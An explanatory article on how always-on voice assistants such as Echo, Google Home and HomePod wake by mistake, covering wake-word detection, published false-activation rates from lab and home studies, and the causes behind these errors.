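# Ambient listening AI and the accidental recording of private speech

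## How always-on microphones work and what happens to the sound

Ambient listening AI includes voice assistants and recording devices whose microphones stay on so that people can use them without pressing a button. The most familiar are smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo (with Alexa), Google's Home and Nest, and Apple's HomePod (with Siri). Phones run the same assistants, and companies now also build always-on microphones into glasses and pendants. Most of these devices wait for a wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google" that starts the assistant.

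Sometimes a device starts up when nobody has said its wake word or pressed its button, which is called an accidental activation. The device may then record what people nearby are saying and send the recording outside the room. It may record its owner or a bystander, meaning someone, such as a guest, who neither owns nor operates the device. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, how much sound is sent, who can hear it afterwards, and how the law treats unintended recordings.

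### From the microphone to the server

When people say that a smart speaker "is listening", they can mean anything from a chip comparing sounds to a company keeping recordings. The phrase covers four steps: hearing, activating, sending and storing.

A device that is only listening holds the last moments of sound in a short memory buffer. It constantly overwrites this buffer, so nobody could recover yesterday's conversation from it. According to Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), an Echo keeps the buffer in temporary memory and writes no audio to permanent storage. Google says in *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* that the snippets are a few seconds long.

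The device activates when its software finds a pattern in the buffer close enough to the wake word. A light comes on, and the device treats the speech that follows as a command. Sending means that the device streams the sound to the company's servers, which have the computing power to work out the words. Storing means that the company keeps the audio or a transcript after the assistant has answered. Capture, a term that matters for the legal questions, means turning speech into a recording or transcript that outlasts the buffer.

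Each of these steps can happen without the next. A device can activate without sending audio. On capable devices, for example, Siri processes the audio of a request entirely on the device, according to Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025). A company can also receive audio without keeping it, as Google does by default with Assistant recordings. Researchers studying a speaker therefore need a separate signal for each step. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) used the device's light as evidence that it was interpreting sound, a burst of network traffic as evidence that it was transmitting, and an entry in the user's online activity log as evidence that the company had made a recording.

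### One command through an Amazon Echo

Companies publish only an outline of this path. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) gives the most detailed public account. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full control of the operating system on a first-generation Echo running firmware from October 2019, extracted the keys that encrypted its connection to Amazon, and read the traffic. Their figures describe one model and the software of 2019–2020, although Amazon's own documents confirm several parts of the account.

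Suppose someone says "Alexa, what's the weather?" A small speech model on the Echo checks the incoming sound for the wake word. The model for one of the alternative wake words, "Computer", took up less than 2 megabytes, and wake-word detection used about half of the device's processor time. The software expresses its certainty as a score from 0 to 1:

- Above 0.57, the device accepts the sound as the wake word. While it is playing music or handling a call, this threshold drops to 0.43.
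- From 0.1 up to the threshold, the software logs a "near miss". The light stays off and no audio goes to Amazon.

When an Echo accepts a sound as its wake word, its light comes on and it begins streaming audio to the server, along with the position where it detected the word. The stream deliberately starts slightly earlier, and Schönherr and colleagues measured about half a second of sound before the wake word. *Enable Wake Word Verification*, Amazon's guide for manufacturers that build Alexa into their products, requires 500 milliseconds of this "pre-roll" because it helps the system gauge background noise. Even a correct activation therefore records sound from just before the wake word.

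A larger model on Amazon's server then checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, the server signals the device to close the stream, and the light goes out. In the researchers' tests, this took 1 to 2 seconds, by which time the Echo had uploaded at least that much sound. If the server also detects a wake word, it transcribes the request and returns a spoken answer, and the stream normally ends when the answer begins. When both models wrongly detect the wake word, 10 seconds or more of ordinary talk can easily reach the server. Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft also use server checks.

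The server check can cut an accidental recording short, but it cannot stop the first second or two of sound from leaving the house, because it needs that sound to work.

Amazon added a different filter for television advertisements that mention Alexa. The Echo compared sound with a list stored on the device of 50 acoustic fingerprints, which are compact signatures of particular broadcasts, and the server held a longer list. The Echo also reported its matches to Amazon from time to time. Schönherr and colleagues worried that Amazon could use these reports to build viewing profiles, though they did not show that it had.

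### Why the two errors pull against each other

A wake-word detector can respond to sound that was not the wake word (a false accept) or fail to respond when someone says the wake word (a false reject). For a given detector, changing the threshold makes one error more common and the other less common.

Suppose that over a few weeks, the members of a household say the wake word 100 times, while their conversation and television produce 1,000 other sounds that slightly resemble it. A wake word mumbled across a noisy kitchen might score only 0.5, while "a lesson", spoken clearly on television, might score 0.6. Because the scores overlap, no threshold would accept every wake word and reject every other sound.

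| Threshold | False rejects (of 100 real wake words) | False accepts (of 1,000 other sounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.57 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.57 to 0.75 prevents eight accidental activations but means the household has to repeat fourteen commands. Lowering it to 0.43 causes more accidental activations but fewer repeated commands. The Echo's threshold presumably fell during music because real wake words are harder to detect over a song, and Amazon accepted more false alarms to catch them.

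A good detector can still produce many false activations. In the example, the detector at 0.57 rejects 99% of the similar sounds, yet 10 of its 104 activations are false. If the same household said the wake word only 10 times and left the television on as before, false activations would outnumber real ones.

A second, more accurate model on the server eases the trade-off. If it rejected six of the ten false accepts, six of the household's uploads would be very short and four would be longer. The server can also reject real commands, because Amazon discards any utterance in which its server doesn't find the wake word.

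Manufacturers have a reason to set their thresholds low, because a missed command annoys the user at once, whereas a false accept may go unnoticed. Google lets customers adjust a speaker's sensitivity. On its help page, Google recommends lowering it if the speaker often wakes by mistake and raising it if the speaker often fails to respond. The setting applies to everyone who uses the device, including guests who had no say in it.

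### What has changed since 2020

The Echo still handles audio in broadly the same way, though the exact thresholds may well have changed. Amazon states in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that, by default, the device doesn't store or send audio before a wake word or button press. The audio it then streams still includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe the same server check.

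The companies have made bigger changes to where they process the command itself. Apple has moved this work onto the device, at least for iPhones with an A12 chip or later and for certain languages. Amazon once let some Echo owners choose to have the device carry out commands without first sending the audio to a server, but it withdrew that option on March 28, 2025. Popular Science reported in *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* that the company said its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud. The headline overstates the change, which applied only to speech after an activation. The change still matters for accidental activations, because any sound that passes the Echo's local check now goes to Amazon's servers.

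Storage also differs between companies, and some keep transcripts even when they don't keep audio. Apple does not store Siri audio unless the user opts in, but it keeps transcripts for up to two years under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Amazon lets users have recordings and transcripts deleted after 3 or 18 months, or save no recordings at all. If they save none, Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a chat. Google's newer home assistant, Gemini for Home, saves a user's activity, including voice queries, for 18 months by default if the user has turned on voice recognition and the Home History setting. Google also uses that activity to train AI models, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

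A company's promise not to keep recordings therefore protects less than it seems to if it still keeps the transcripts. If someone mentions a diagnosis or a debt during an accidental activation, the transcript reveals most of what the audio would.

### Devices that need no wake word, or only one

Classic smart speakers still rely mainly on a wake word to activate, but two other kinds of device work without one some or all of the time.

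Some assistants keep listening for a follow-up after answering, so the user doesn't have to repeat the wake word. Amazon offered this as an option called Follow-Up Mode in 2018. It now turns the mode on for compatible Echo devices whenever a customer joins Alexa+, its generative AI assistant, and the mode stays on if the customer later leaves, unless someone turns it off. Google offers a similar feature for Gemini for Home, but a user has to enable it, after which it works for everyone in the house, including guests. The microphone stays active "for a few seconds" after an answer while lights pulse on the device, according to Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*.

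In that window the software has to work out whether a sentence is a request to the assistant or a remark to someone else in the room. This is harder than spotting one familiar word, since requests and remarks can sound exactly alike. Amazon concedes that Alexa may get this wrong when a person asks a question and then turns to talk to somebody else. Google says Gemini has become better at telling commands from household chatter. Android Authority reports that Google has also announced fewer accidental wake-ups, but without figures that would show how large the improvement is.

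Continuous recorders, which include some AI pendants and meeting notetakers, don't use a wake word. They record or transcribe everything in range until someone switches them off, so false accepts hardly apply to them. They capture private speech during normal operation, and the person speaking may not be the one who chose to record.

### Do speakers record all the time?

Dubois and colleagues tested smart speakers in 2020 and found no evidence of the constant recording that many people suspect. The speakers did wake up frequently without a wake word, mostly for short periods.

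Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television dialogue to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain (one speaker was available only in the American tests). They filmed the speakers' lights, captured network traffic with a router, and checked the activity logs that Amazon and Google make available to users. Secret recording should have shown up as a mismatch between these sources. For the speakers with logs, the camera footage and the log matched on at least 96% of accidental activations. In four cases a speaker lit up but no entry appeared in the log, and for three of those the researchers found traffic that looked like an audio upload. In one case the camera missed an activation that appeared in the log. The researchers judged that the risk of secret recording was not significant.

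Network traffic alone could not have settled the question. The connections were encrypted, so the team could only look for bursts of data, and the HomePod's ordinary background traffic produced bigger bursts than some of its activations did. Apple also offered no activity log to check against. Schönherr and colleagues partly resolved this by decrypting what their Echo sent, and they confirmed that it transmitted microphone sound only while its light was on. From the pattern of traffic, they concluded the same about the other brands they tested, except for a Xiaomi speaker that seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word for a second check without lighting up.

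Neither study covered phones, which attract much of the public's suspicion, or the follow-up modes that Amazon and Google have since promoted. Both found repeated accidental recordings rather than constant recording. Most lasted only a few seconds, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a sensitive part of a conversation.

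## How often devices record by mistake

Published estimates of accidental recording range from about once a month to 19 times a day. Part of that gap comes from real differences between speakers and between homes, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided the count by.

### Three measures of the same mistake

Laboratory studies usually report accidental activations per hour of sound. Researchers play speech to a device for a known time and count the activations. Readers can multiply the hourly rate by the approximate hours of talk and television in a room to estimate how often a device there will activate by mistake.

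The amount of speech in an hour of sound varies, so some researchers also report activations per 10,000 words. This rate is better for comparing kinds of dialogue because fast talkers don't inflate it.

Studies of real users mostly report the share of stored recordings that were unintended, which researchers calculate from the history that Amazon or Google keeps for an account. This share describes what the company holds about a household, and it depends heavily on how much the household uses the assistant. If a speaker activates by mistake once a day, accidental recordings will make up about 2% of the total for a family that gives 50 commands a day, and a third for a family that gives two.

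Even the two laboratory rates, activations per hour and activations per word, can rank the same material differently. When Dubois and colleagues played television to smart speakers, *The West Wing* caused the most activations per hour, a total of 4.26 across all the speakers and wake words tested. That works out to about 4.9 per 10,000 words. *Narcos* caused the most per word, at 6.21 per 10,000, which works out to about 2.8 an hour. *The West Wing* had the higher hourly rate because its characters speak about 145 words a minute, compared with 76 in *Narcos*.

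### A million words of television

The 134 hours of sound in that experiment came from 217 episodes of 12 Netflix shows and contained just over a million words. Dubois and colleagues tested a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke (which ran Microsoft's assistant, Cortana) and four Amazon Echo Dots, two second-generation and two third-generation. Echo owners can choose "Alexa", "Amazon", "Computer" or "Echo" as the wake word, so the team ran extra rounds to test all four on both generations, for a total of 11 combinations of speaker and wake word.

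The speakers stood in a cabinet insulated from outside noise, while ordinary loudspeakers played the shows at about the volume of a casual conversation. The team reset every device to factory settings and gave it a new account. They played all the episodes twice in Boston, starting in November 2019, and twice in London, starting in January 2020, for a total of 536 hours.

Whenever a speaker lit up, the researchers searched the subtitles from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after. They ignored the activation if they found the exact wake word and counted it as accidental if they didn't. They based their main counts on the camera rather than on network traffic or the companies' activity logs, because only the camera worked reliably for every speaker. They also checked each detection by hand.

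The three worst results in the American runs were 54 distinct accidental activations for the Invoke, 53 for the second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo", and 51 for the HomePod. Over 134 hours of television, that is 0.38 to 0.40 an hour. A third-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" reached only 0.18 an hour on the show that activated it most often, so its average across all the shows must have been lower.

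The 54 activations are distinct ones because the team merged the two American plays before counting. An activation at a given line of dialogue counted once, whether it happened in one play or both. A household normally watches an episode once, and the rate for a single play depends on how many activations recurred. If none had recurred, the Invoke would have averaged 27 per play, or 0.20 an hour. If all had recurred, the rate would have been 0.40 an hour. When the researchers replayed the relevant scenes, most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of all the runs, so the rate for a single viewing was probably in the lower half of that range.

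The researchers also could not rule out that the camera had missed some activations, and they describe their counts as a lower bound. Any undercount is probably small for the Amazon and Google speakers, since the camera and the activity logs agreed almost perfectly, but the researchers had no log to check for the HomePod or the Invoke.

The London speakers activated less often than the Boston ones, except for the Echo Dots set to "Amazon". For each speaker, at most five activations occurred in both cities. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had installed different software in the two countries or whether the rooms and chance explained the difference.

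To estimate how much speech an accidental activation might capture, the team measured how long the light stayed on. The median was 4 seconds or less on every speaker, according to the detailed results, although a summary in the same paper gives 5. A quarter of the HomePod's activations lasted 7 seconds or more. One in ten lasted at least 10 seconds on the HomePod, 9 on the Google Home Mini and 8 on the second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo". At the shows' average pace of 131 words a minute, 4 seconds is about nine words, which is enough to reveal a medical test result, and 10 seconds is about 22 words.

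### Where "0.95 an hour" and "19 times a day" come from

The most quoted result from this experiment is 0.95 accidental activations an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. Both rates appear in the paper's abstract and come from a single pairing of device and show, the second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. The same speaker averaged 0.40 activations an hour across all 12 shows.

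*Riverdale* supplied about 11 hours of sound and 70,000 words, so the rate of 0.95 per hour is based on only about ten activations. With counts this small, the highest rate among 132 combinations of show, speaker and wake word is probably partly due to chance.

On the project's web page, Dubois and colleagues attribute the rate of 0.95 an hour to the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. This is probably an error, because in the paper's results the Home Mini's highest rate was 0.60 an hour, during *The Big Bang Theory*.

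The older figure of "19 times a day" comes from preliminary findings that Dubois and colleagues released in February 2020. Over 125 hours of television, the speakers they tested woke between 1.5 and 19 times per day on average. The Independent reported that smart speakers could accidentally record their users up to 19 times a day. But a "day" in the experiment meant 24 hours of uninterrupted television dialogue, which few speakers are ever exposed to.

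The number has also been out of date since July 2020, when the team improved its analysis and replaced the preliminary findings. Nineteen mistaken activations in 24 hours is about 0.8 an hour, twice the worst average in the final paper, 0.40. At that lower rate, a speaker in a room with five hours of speech a day would activate by mistake about twice a day.

### News, audiobooks and dinner parties

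Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers with a wider range of sound than television drama: five television shows, four American newscasts, and several collections of recorded speech used to develop speech recognition. They prepared a 24-hour sample from each source. The smart speakers stood about 1 meter from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor taped over each indicator light.

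The researchers played every sample twice. They then replayed a ten-second clip around each suspected activation ten more times and kept only the activations that happened again. Two reviewers watched the video and discarded any activation caused by the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". These rules were stricter than those of Dubois and colleagues, who would have counted an activation caused by "Alexandria".

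Four of the smart speakers listened for Chinese or German and rarely reacted to English. The table gives the results for the seven English wake words. The main count covers 12 samples totaling 288 hours, and the last column covers a separate 24-hour sample of dinner-party conversation.

| Wake word | Accidental activations in 288 hours | Per hour | In 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
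| Cortana | 197 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Alexa | 99 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 0.27 | 3 |
| Amazon | 57 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.15 | 0 |
| OK/Hey Google | 16 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 0.03 | 1 |

The hourly averages combine samples with very different results. A full day of ABC's evening news never activated the speaker set to "Alexa", while a day of people reading aloud from the Wall Street Journal activated it 22 times.

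Schönherr and colleagues, like Dubois and colleagues, found that most speakers wake by mistake between a few times a week and several times a day when speech plays constantly. Schönherr and colleagues write that the other team's work confirms their results, but the two teams' rates for the HomePod differ by a factor of more than ten. It woke by mistake 0.38 times an hour in Boston, among the three worst speakers there, and 0.03 times an hour in the German laboratory, the lowest rate of any English-language speaker tested.

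The replay rule probably explains some of this. Schönherr and colleagues found that the HomePod's activations were harder to reproduce than those of the Amazon and Google speakers, so their procedure would have removed more of the HomePod's. Different software versions, rooms and volumes may account for the rest. Until someone repeats both procedures on the same device, neither HomePod figure deserves much weight.

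Of the two teams' samples, the dinner-party sample is the closest to the conversation a smart speaker would pick up at home. It comes from recordings of groups of four people eating together in real houses, with microphones placed around the rooms. The average number of accidental activations per 24 hours fell from 16 to one for "Cortana" and from eight to one for "Alexa", but rose from about five to ten for "Amazon" and from about one to seven for "OK/Hey Google".

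Schönherr and colleagues attribute the lower total to diners speaking fewer words per hour than newsreaders or actors. One day of sound is too little to establish a rate for any of these wake words, but it does suggest that scaling all the television results by the same factor would not give accurate household estimates.

The team also estimated how many accidental activations got past the company's server, which checks for the wake word again. They assumed the server had accepted the sound if the light stayed on for more than 2 seconds or the assistant answered. For many wake words, about half of the accidental activations passed, but for "Cortana" only 8 of 197 did.

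The Cortana speaker woke twice as often as the one set to "Alexa". But if half of the Alexa activations passed the server check, Alexa produced about 50 of the longer recordings and Cortana produced eight. The number of activations matters more to someone who objects to any unexpected upload, since even a rejected activation sends a second or two of sound. For someone worried about whole sentences being recorded, the number of longer recordings is more relevant.

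### Evidence from people's homes

Laboratory tests show how a smart speaker reacts to a chosen soundtrack. Researchers have studied ordinary use by asking owners to look through the recordings their speakers have saved.

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). A browser extension picked five recordings at random from each person's history and played them during the survey, without giving the researchers access to the audio. Owners identified 1.7% of the recordings as television, radio or music and 2.9% as noise. In another 6.3%, someone was talking but not to the device. One owner explained that a visiting friend was also called Alexa.

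Together these make up about 11%. Malkin and colleagues counted only the mistakes that Amazon and Google had not detected, because the extension removed entries with labels such as "interaction not intended for Alexa" before choosing its five recordings.

For *Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an extension that counts the recordings in a user's Alexa history that Amazon has marked as unintended. Ten people tried it and seven reported their totals. Amazon had marked 10,009 of those seven users' 51,902 recordings, or 19%. The share for individual users ranged from 6.5% (725 of 11,098) to 25.2% (2,626 of 10,411).

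That total includes entries marked "audio could not be understood", so a mumbled request for a timer would count as unintended. It would also leave out accidental activations that Alexa processed as real commands. The sample is very small, and participants had to own a particular brand of smart light, which suggests their homes had more gadgets than most.

Neither study gives a complete count, but combining them allows a rough guess. If a household matched both, Amazon would have marked 19% of its recordings, and 11% of the other 81% would be mistakes that Amazon had missed, for a total of about 28%. The guess is rough because the studies covered different people at different times and some of the marked entries were real commands. Still, it shows that a history can contain many more accidental recordings than Amazon marked.

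Owners are unlikely to find and correct these mistakes themselves. In the 2019 survey, 56% did not know that they could review their recordings. All seven people who gave Le and colleagues their totals were surprised by the unintended recordings they found. One recalled hearing Alexa give random answers on some of these occasions but had not noticed the others.

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) report a much lower number in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*. They placed fifth-generation Echo Dots in the homes of 15 older adults or couples for four weeks. Each speaker had a recorder beside it that switched on when the Echo's blue light did and kept running for 10 seconds after the light went out. The researchers could therefore listen to what had happened instead of relying on Amazon's labels. Among 2,552 exchanges with Alexa, they found 15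 accidental activations, which is 0.6% of exchanges, or about one per home over the four weeks.

The participants also said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa" 49 times. Mahmood and colleagues classed these as human errors, but Amazon marked them as not intended for Alexa. Le and colleagues' extension would have counted them as unintended recordings, even though the speakers were trying to use the device.

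Eleven of the 15 homes had only one resident, so there was probably less conversation to set off the speaker than in a family home. The researchers also counted exchanges, each made up of a request and a response, so they may have left out some times when the light came on and nothing else happened. But this is also the newest speaker in any of these studies, and better software may partly explain the low count.

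### Converting one measure into another

The laboratory rates can be converted to a share of all recordings, for comparison with the shares that people find in their histories. A speaker that wakes by mistake 0.3 times an hour, which is within the range of the laboratory results, would make 1.5 accidental recordings a day in a household with five hours of conversation or television near it. If the household also gives it 10 real commands a day, accidental recordings would make up 13% of the 11.5 total.

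In general, if a speaker makes *e* errors per hour of speech, and the household has *h* hours of speech and gives *c* commands a day, then:

accidental share = (*e* × *h*) ÷ (*e* × *h* + *c*)

At the television shows' average pace, the same household's five hours contain about 39,000 words, so the speaker records by mistake about 0.4 times per 10,000 words. Its 1.5 accidental recordings a day are also equivalent to 0.3 an hour, or 13% of its recordings.

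Changing only the number of commands has a large effect on the share:

| Real commands a day | Accidental recordings a day | Accidental share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 5% |

Four recordings a day is realistic, since the typical owner in the 2019 survey had 1,850 from about 14 months, or a little over four a day. A quarter of such a household's recordings could be accidental even if its speaker performed no worse than the ones in the laboratories.

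The table covers nearly the same range as the 6–25% that Le and colleagues reported, but differences in use don't fully explain their results. Their three highest shares, all above 22%, came from people with more than 10,000 recordings each. If heavy use were the main influence, those people should have had some of the lowest shares. They may have had several speakers, or televisions on for most of the day, but the researchers did not measure either.

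At the laboratory rate of 1.5 accidents a day, each of the 15 homes in the month-long study would have had 42 in four weeks, but the researchers found one per home. Some of that 40-fold difference must come from quieter homes and a narrower count, but it is so large that the speaker itself had probably improved as well.

The evidence suggests that an older smart speaker in a talkative home activates by accident up to about twice a day. A newer speaker in a quiet home might do so once a month. No published results support a figure of 19 a day in ordinary use. A speaker that activates by accident 1.5 times a day does so about 550 times a year. If one in ten of those activations lasts 10 seconds or more, as on the HomePod, about 55 of them could each capture a couple of full sentences.

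### The missing measurements

These numbers describe hardware from several years ago. None of the studies tested Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published an accidental activation rate for either assistant, or for smart glasses or earbuds.

The closest recent figure comes from *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), which presents a software filter for catching accidental activations after a device has woken. Its developers tested the filter on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human reviewers labeled 1,309 (36%) as unintentional. That share is higher than any from the home studies, but the developers assembled the interactions to test a filter, so accidental activations may be more or less common among them than in a household.

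Product reviewers often test new speakers for the opposite error, missed commands. The *Amazon Echo Studio 2025 Speaker Review* from RTINGS reports that the microphone did an outstanding job of recognizing commands, even in noisy surroundings. This means few false rejects, but it doesn't show how often the speaker wakes when nobody has called it. The reviewers used the regular version of Alexa because they couldn't install Alexa+.

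Even a reliable error rate from laboratory tests would not be enough to estimate how often glasses and earbuds record people by mistake. Wearers take them to work, onto trains and into other people's homes, while a kitchen speaker stays within range of one household and its guests. No study has measured how many hours of speech the wearable devices pick up in those places or how much of it comes from bystanders.

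## Why devices wake without their wake word

Devices wake by mistake for four main reasons. People may say a phrase that sounds like the wake word. A sound may score so close to the detector's threshold that tiny differences determine whether the device wakes. Foreign or unclear speech can set off a detector even when a person would hear no resemblance to the wake word. Faulty hardware or software can start a recording regardless of what anyone says. These causes often overlap, but a fix for one may not help with another.

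### Phrases that sound like the wake word

When Consumer Reports asked Amazon in 2019 why its speakers woke by mistake, a spokeswoman said that a word in background conversation sometimes sounded like the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues found many such phrases when they played television and other recordings to smart speakers:

| Wake word | Phrases that woke the speaker |
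|---|---|
| Alexa | "a lesson", "I messed up", "I care about" |
| Computer | "commuter", "going camping", "nuclear accident" |
| Echo | "head coach", "pickle", "he was quiet" |
| Amazon | "it was a", "life goes on" |
| OK/Hey Google | "OK, cool", "maybe I don't like the cold" |
| Hey Siri | "a city", "I'm sorry", "hey, Charity" |
| Cortana | "Montana", "quartet", "according to" |

A speaker set to wake to "Computer" also woke to "commuter", which lacks only one of its consonants, and to "nuclear accident", which few people would confuse with it. Names such as "Peter" and "Utah" woke it too, perhaps because they seldom occur in the recordings that companies use to train detectors. Sounds other than speech rarely had any effect. A ringing phone woke a speaker set to "Amazon" and a car horn woke one set to "Alexa", but about six hours of recorded noise woke none of the 11 speakers that Schönherr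 and colleagues tested.

The same team turned similarity into a formula so that they could predict which phrases would wake a speaker. They used a pronouncing dictionary to write each phrase as a series of phones, the individual sounds of speech. They then counted the edits that turn the wake word into the phrase. Each edit substitutes one phone for another, deletes a phone or inserts an extra one:

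distance = (1.46 × *S* + 1.30 × *D* + 0.24 × *I*) ÷ *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and *N* is the number of phones in the wake word. A smaller distance means a closer match. In the dictionary's notation, "Alexa" and "a lesson" line up like this:

| Phrase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | AH | L | EH | K | S | AH | – |
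| a lesson | AH | L | EH | – | S | AH | N |

"A lesson" drops the K from "Alexa" and adds an N, so its distance is (1.30 + 0.24) ÷ 6, or about 0.26. "A lecture" also takes two edits, but both are substitutions (CH for S and ER for the last vowel), so its distance is (2 × 1.46) ÷ 6, or about 0.49. The two phrases would be equally close to "Alexa" under a plain count of edits.

To find the weights, the researchers played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices, noted which words woke the speakers, and searched for the values that ranked those words closest to the wake word. Insertions got a low weight, so extra sounds matter little as long as the sounds of the wake word are there. The full method also adjusts the weight of each edit for the phones involved, so swapping two vowels counts for less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. The example above treats every phone as average.

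Weighting the edits improved the predictions. Of the 100 words ranked closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker when the edits were weighted, compared with 17 when they were not. For "Alexa", the counts were 24 and 9. The full method also identified phrases in transcripts of real dinner parties, including "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri".

Similar sound still leaves many activations unexplained. The formula accounted for only 255 of the 826 cases in which a word had woken a speaker. The others fell outside the 500 closest words even when the researchers tuned the weights to fit them. *LeakyPick* (2020) found 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot set to "Alexa", and 52 of those differed from the wake word by at least three edits in a simplified phonetic spelling. That spelling leaves out most vowels, and every edit counts the same, so some of the 52 may sound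 closer to "Alexa" than their edit counts suggest.

Intonation can also affect whether a phrase that sounds like the wake word wakes the device. In *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert (2021) collected recordings of 76 people saying the phrases that Schönherr and colleagues had crafted for Amazon's four wake words. Siegert played 5,251 recordings to an Echo Dot, and only 150 of them (2.9%) woke it. Speaking speed made no difference, but intonation did. For example, "collects" tended to wake the Echo when the speaker's pitch rose, but not when it fell. Most of the participants were not native English speakers, and they recorded isolated phrases at home, so the rate in natural conversation could be quite different.

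Schönherr and colleagues concluded that how easily a wake word is confused with other speech depends more on its distance from common words than on its length alone. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) attributes Alexa's vulnerability to its short name, but "Echo" is shorter than "Hey Cortana", and fewer of the 50,000 words resembled it closely enough to wake the speaker (23, against 38). Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, because adding "hey" increases the distance from common words with almost no inconvenience to the user.

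Companies could estimate the risk of false activation before they choose a wake word. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) gives a way to calculate how easily a proposed wake word could be confused with each of the other words in a vocabulary. The result is only a guide, since a detector's accuracy also depends on its design and training.

### Sounds close to the threshold

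A smart speaker may wake at a line of dialogue once and ignore it the next time. Loudspeakers and microphones add slightly different noise each time a recording plays. The detector also divides the sound into short windows, which fall in slightly different places each time. If a phrase usually scores 0.54 on an Echo with a threshold of 0.57, these small changes will occasionally raise its score above the threshold.

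The two main laboratory studies seem to disagree about how consistently the same audio wakes a device. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Schönherr and colleagues found that about 75% of the triggers for Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of ten replays.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Dubois and colleagues kept every activation from their original plays, including those that never happened again, whereas Schönherr and colleagues discarded any that did not recur in any of the ten replays.

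Suppose a speaker activates 100 times in a first run. Sixty activations come from borderline sounds that have a 5% chance of waking the speaker on any replay, and 40 come from stronger triggers that have a 60% chance. After ten replays, about 36 of the borderline sounds will never have woken the speaker again, while nearly all of the stronger triggers will have done so at least once. Discarding the sounds that failed every time raises the share of stronger triggers from 40% to about 63%, with no change in the speaker.

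Timing may also have contributed. Dubois and colleagues replayed most of their scenes three months after the first American tests, and the Echo Dots had largely stopped responding to some that had activated them in both original plays. The researchers suspected that the devices were adapting to the sounds around them, but a general software update could have had the same effect.

Both studies found some errors that recurred reliably. About 21% of the Google Home Mini's activations in the American tests occurred in more than three-quarters of the runs. A company can retrain its detector on the phrases that cause such errors. Chance activations are harder to remove, because the next one may come from a different phrase. They are also hard to investigate at home. Dubois and colleagues often could not wake the speaker by reading the subtitles aloud, even for activations that had recurred.

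### Foreign and unclear speech

Dubois and colleagues found that long stretches of Spanish dialogue set off many of the accidental activations during *Narcos*, the show with the most activations per word. They also noticed heavy accents, quiet voices and singing in scenes that woke the speakers. They warn that people who don't speak English clearly, or who sit far from the device, may face a higher risk.

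Foreign speech does not always cause more activations, however. When Schönherr and colleagues played 24 hours of a Chinese drama to speakers set to English, the seven wake words produced 46 accidental activations, compared with an average of 43 for 24 hours of English-language television. The counts for individual wake words changed much more than the total. "Alexa" fell from about six activations to one, while "Echo" rose from about four to nine, probably in part because the Chinese word for "big brother", *dàgē*, sounds like it.

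A wake word that works well in one language can be a poor choice in another. In German, for example, the wake word "Amazon" resembles *am Sonntag* ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts. In a bilingual household, a detector trained mainly on one language has to process speech in both.

The evidence on accents is weaker. Siegert's 76 participants had 13 native languages between them, and no language group stood out among those whose recordings woke the Echo. A study this small could easily have missed a modest difference. Dubois and colleagues based their warning on listening to samples of television dialogue and did not compare people with different accents saying the same words.

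### Faults in hardware and software

In October 2017, Google gave journalists early units of the Home Mini, a small smart speaker that people could start with a wake phrase or a long press on its top. Artem Russakovskii, the founder of the news site Android Police, put one in his bathroom. The Independent quoted him as saying that it woke thousands of times a day and sent the recordings to Google. Its lights flashed each time, but he wasn't looking at them.

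The Google Home Mini's touch panel was registering presses that nobody had made. Engadget's *Google Home Mini bug could make it record audio 24/7* (2017) reports that Google released an update on October 7 that disabled the long press. Google soon made the change permanent, according to Android Police (2017). The company said the problem had affected a small number of devices, which Privacy International's *Defective touch panel causes pre-release Google Home Mini devices to record* describes as units Google had distributed before the product went on sale.

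The faulty button bypassed the wake-word detector, so a better detector would have made no difference. The number of recordings also far exceeded anything in the laboratory studies, where even the worst smart speakers woke by mistake less than once an hour on average.

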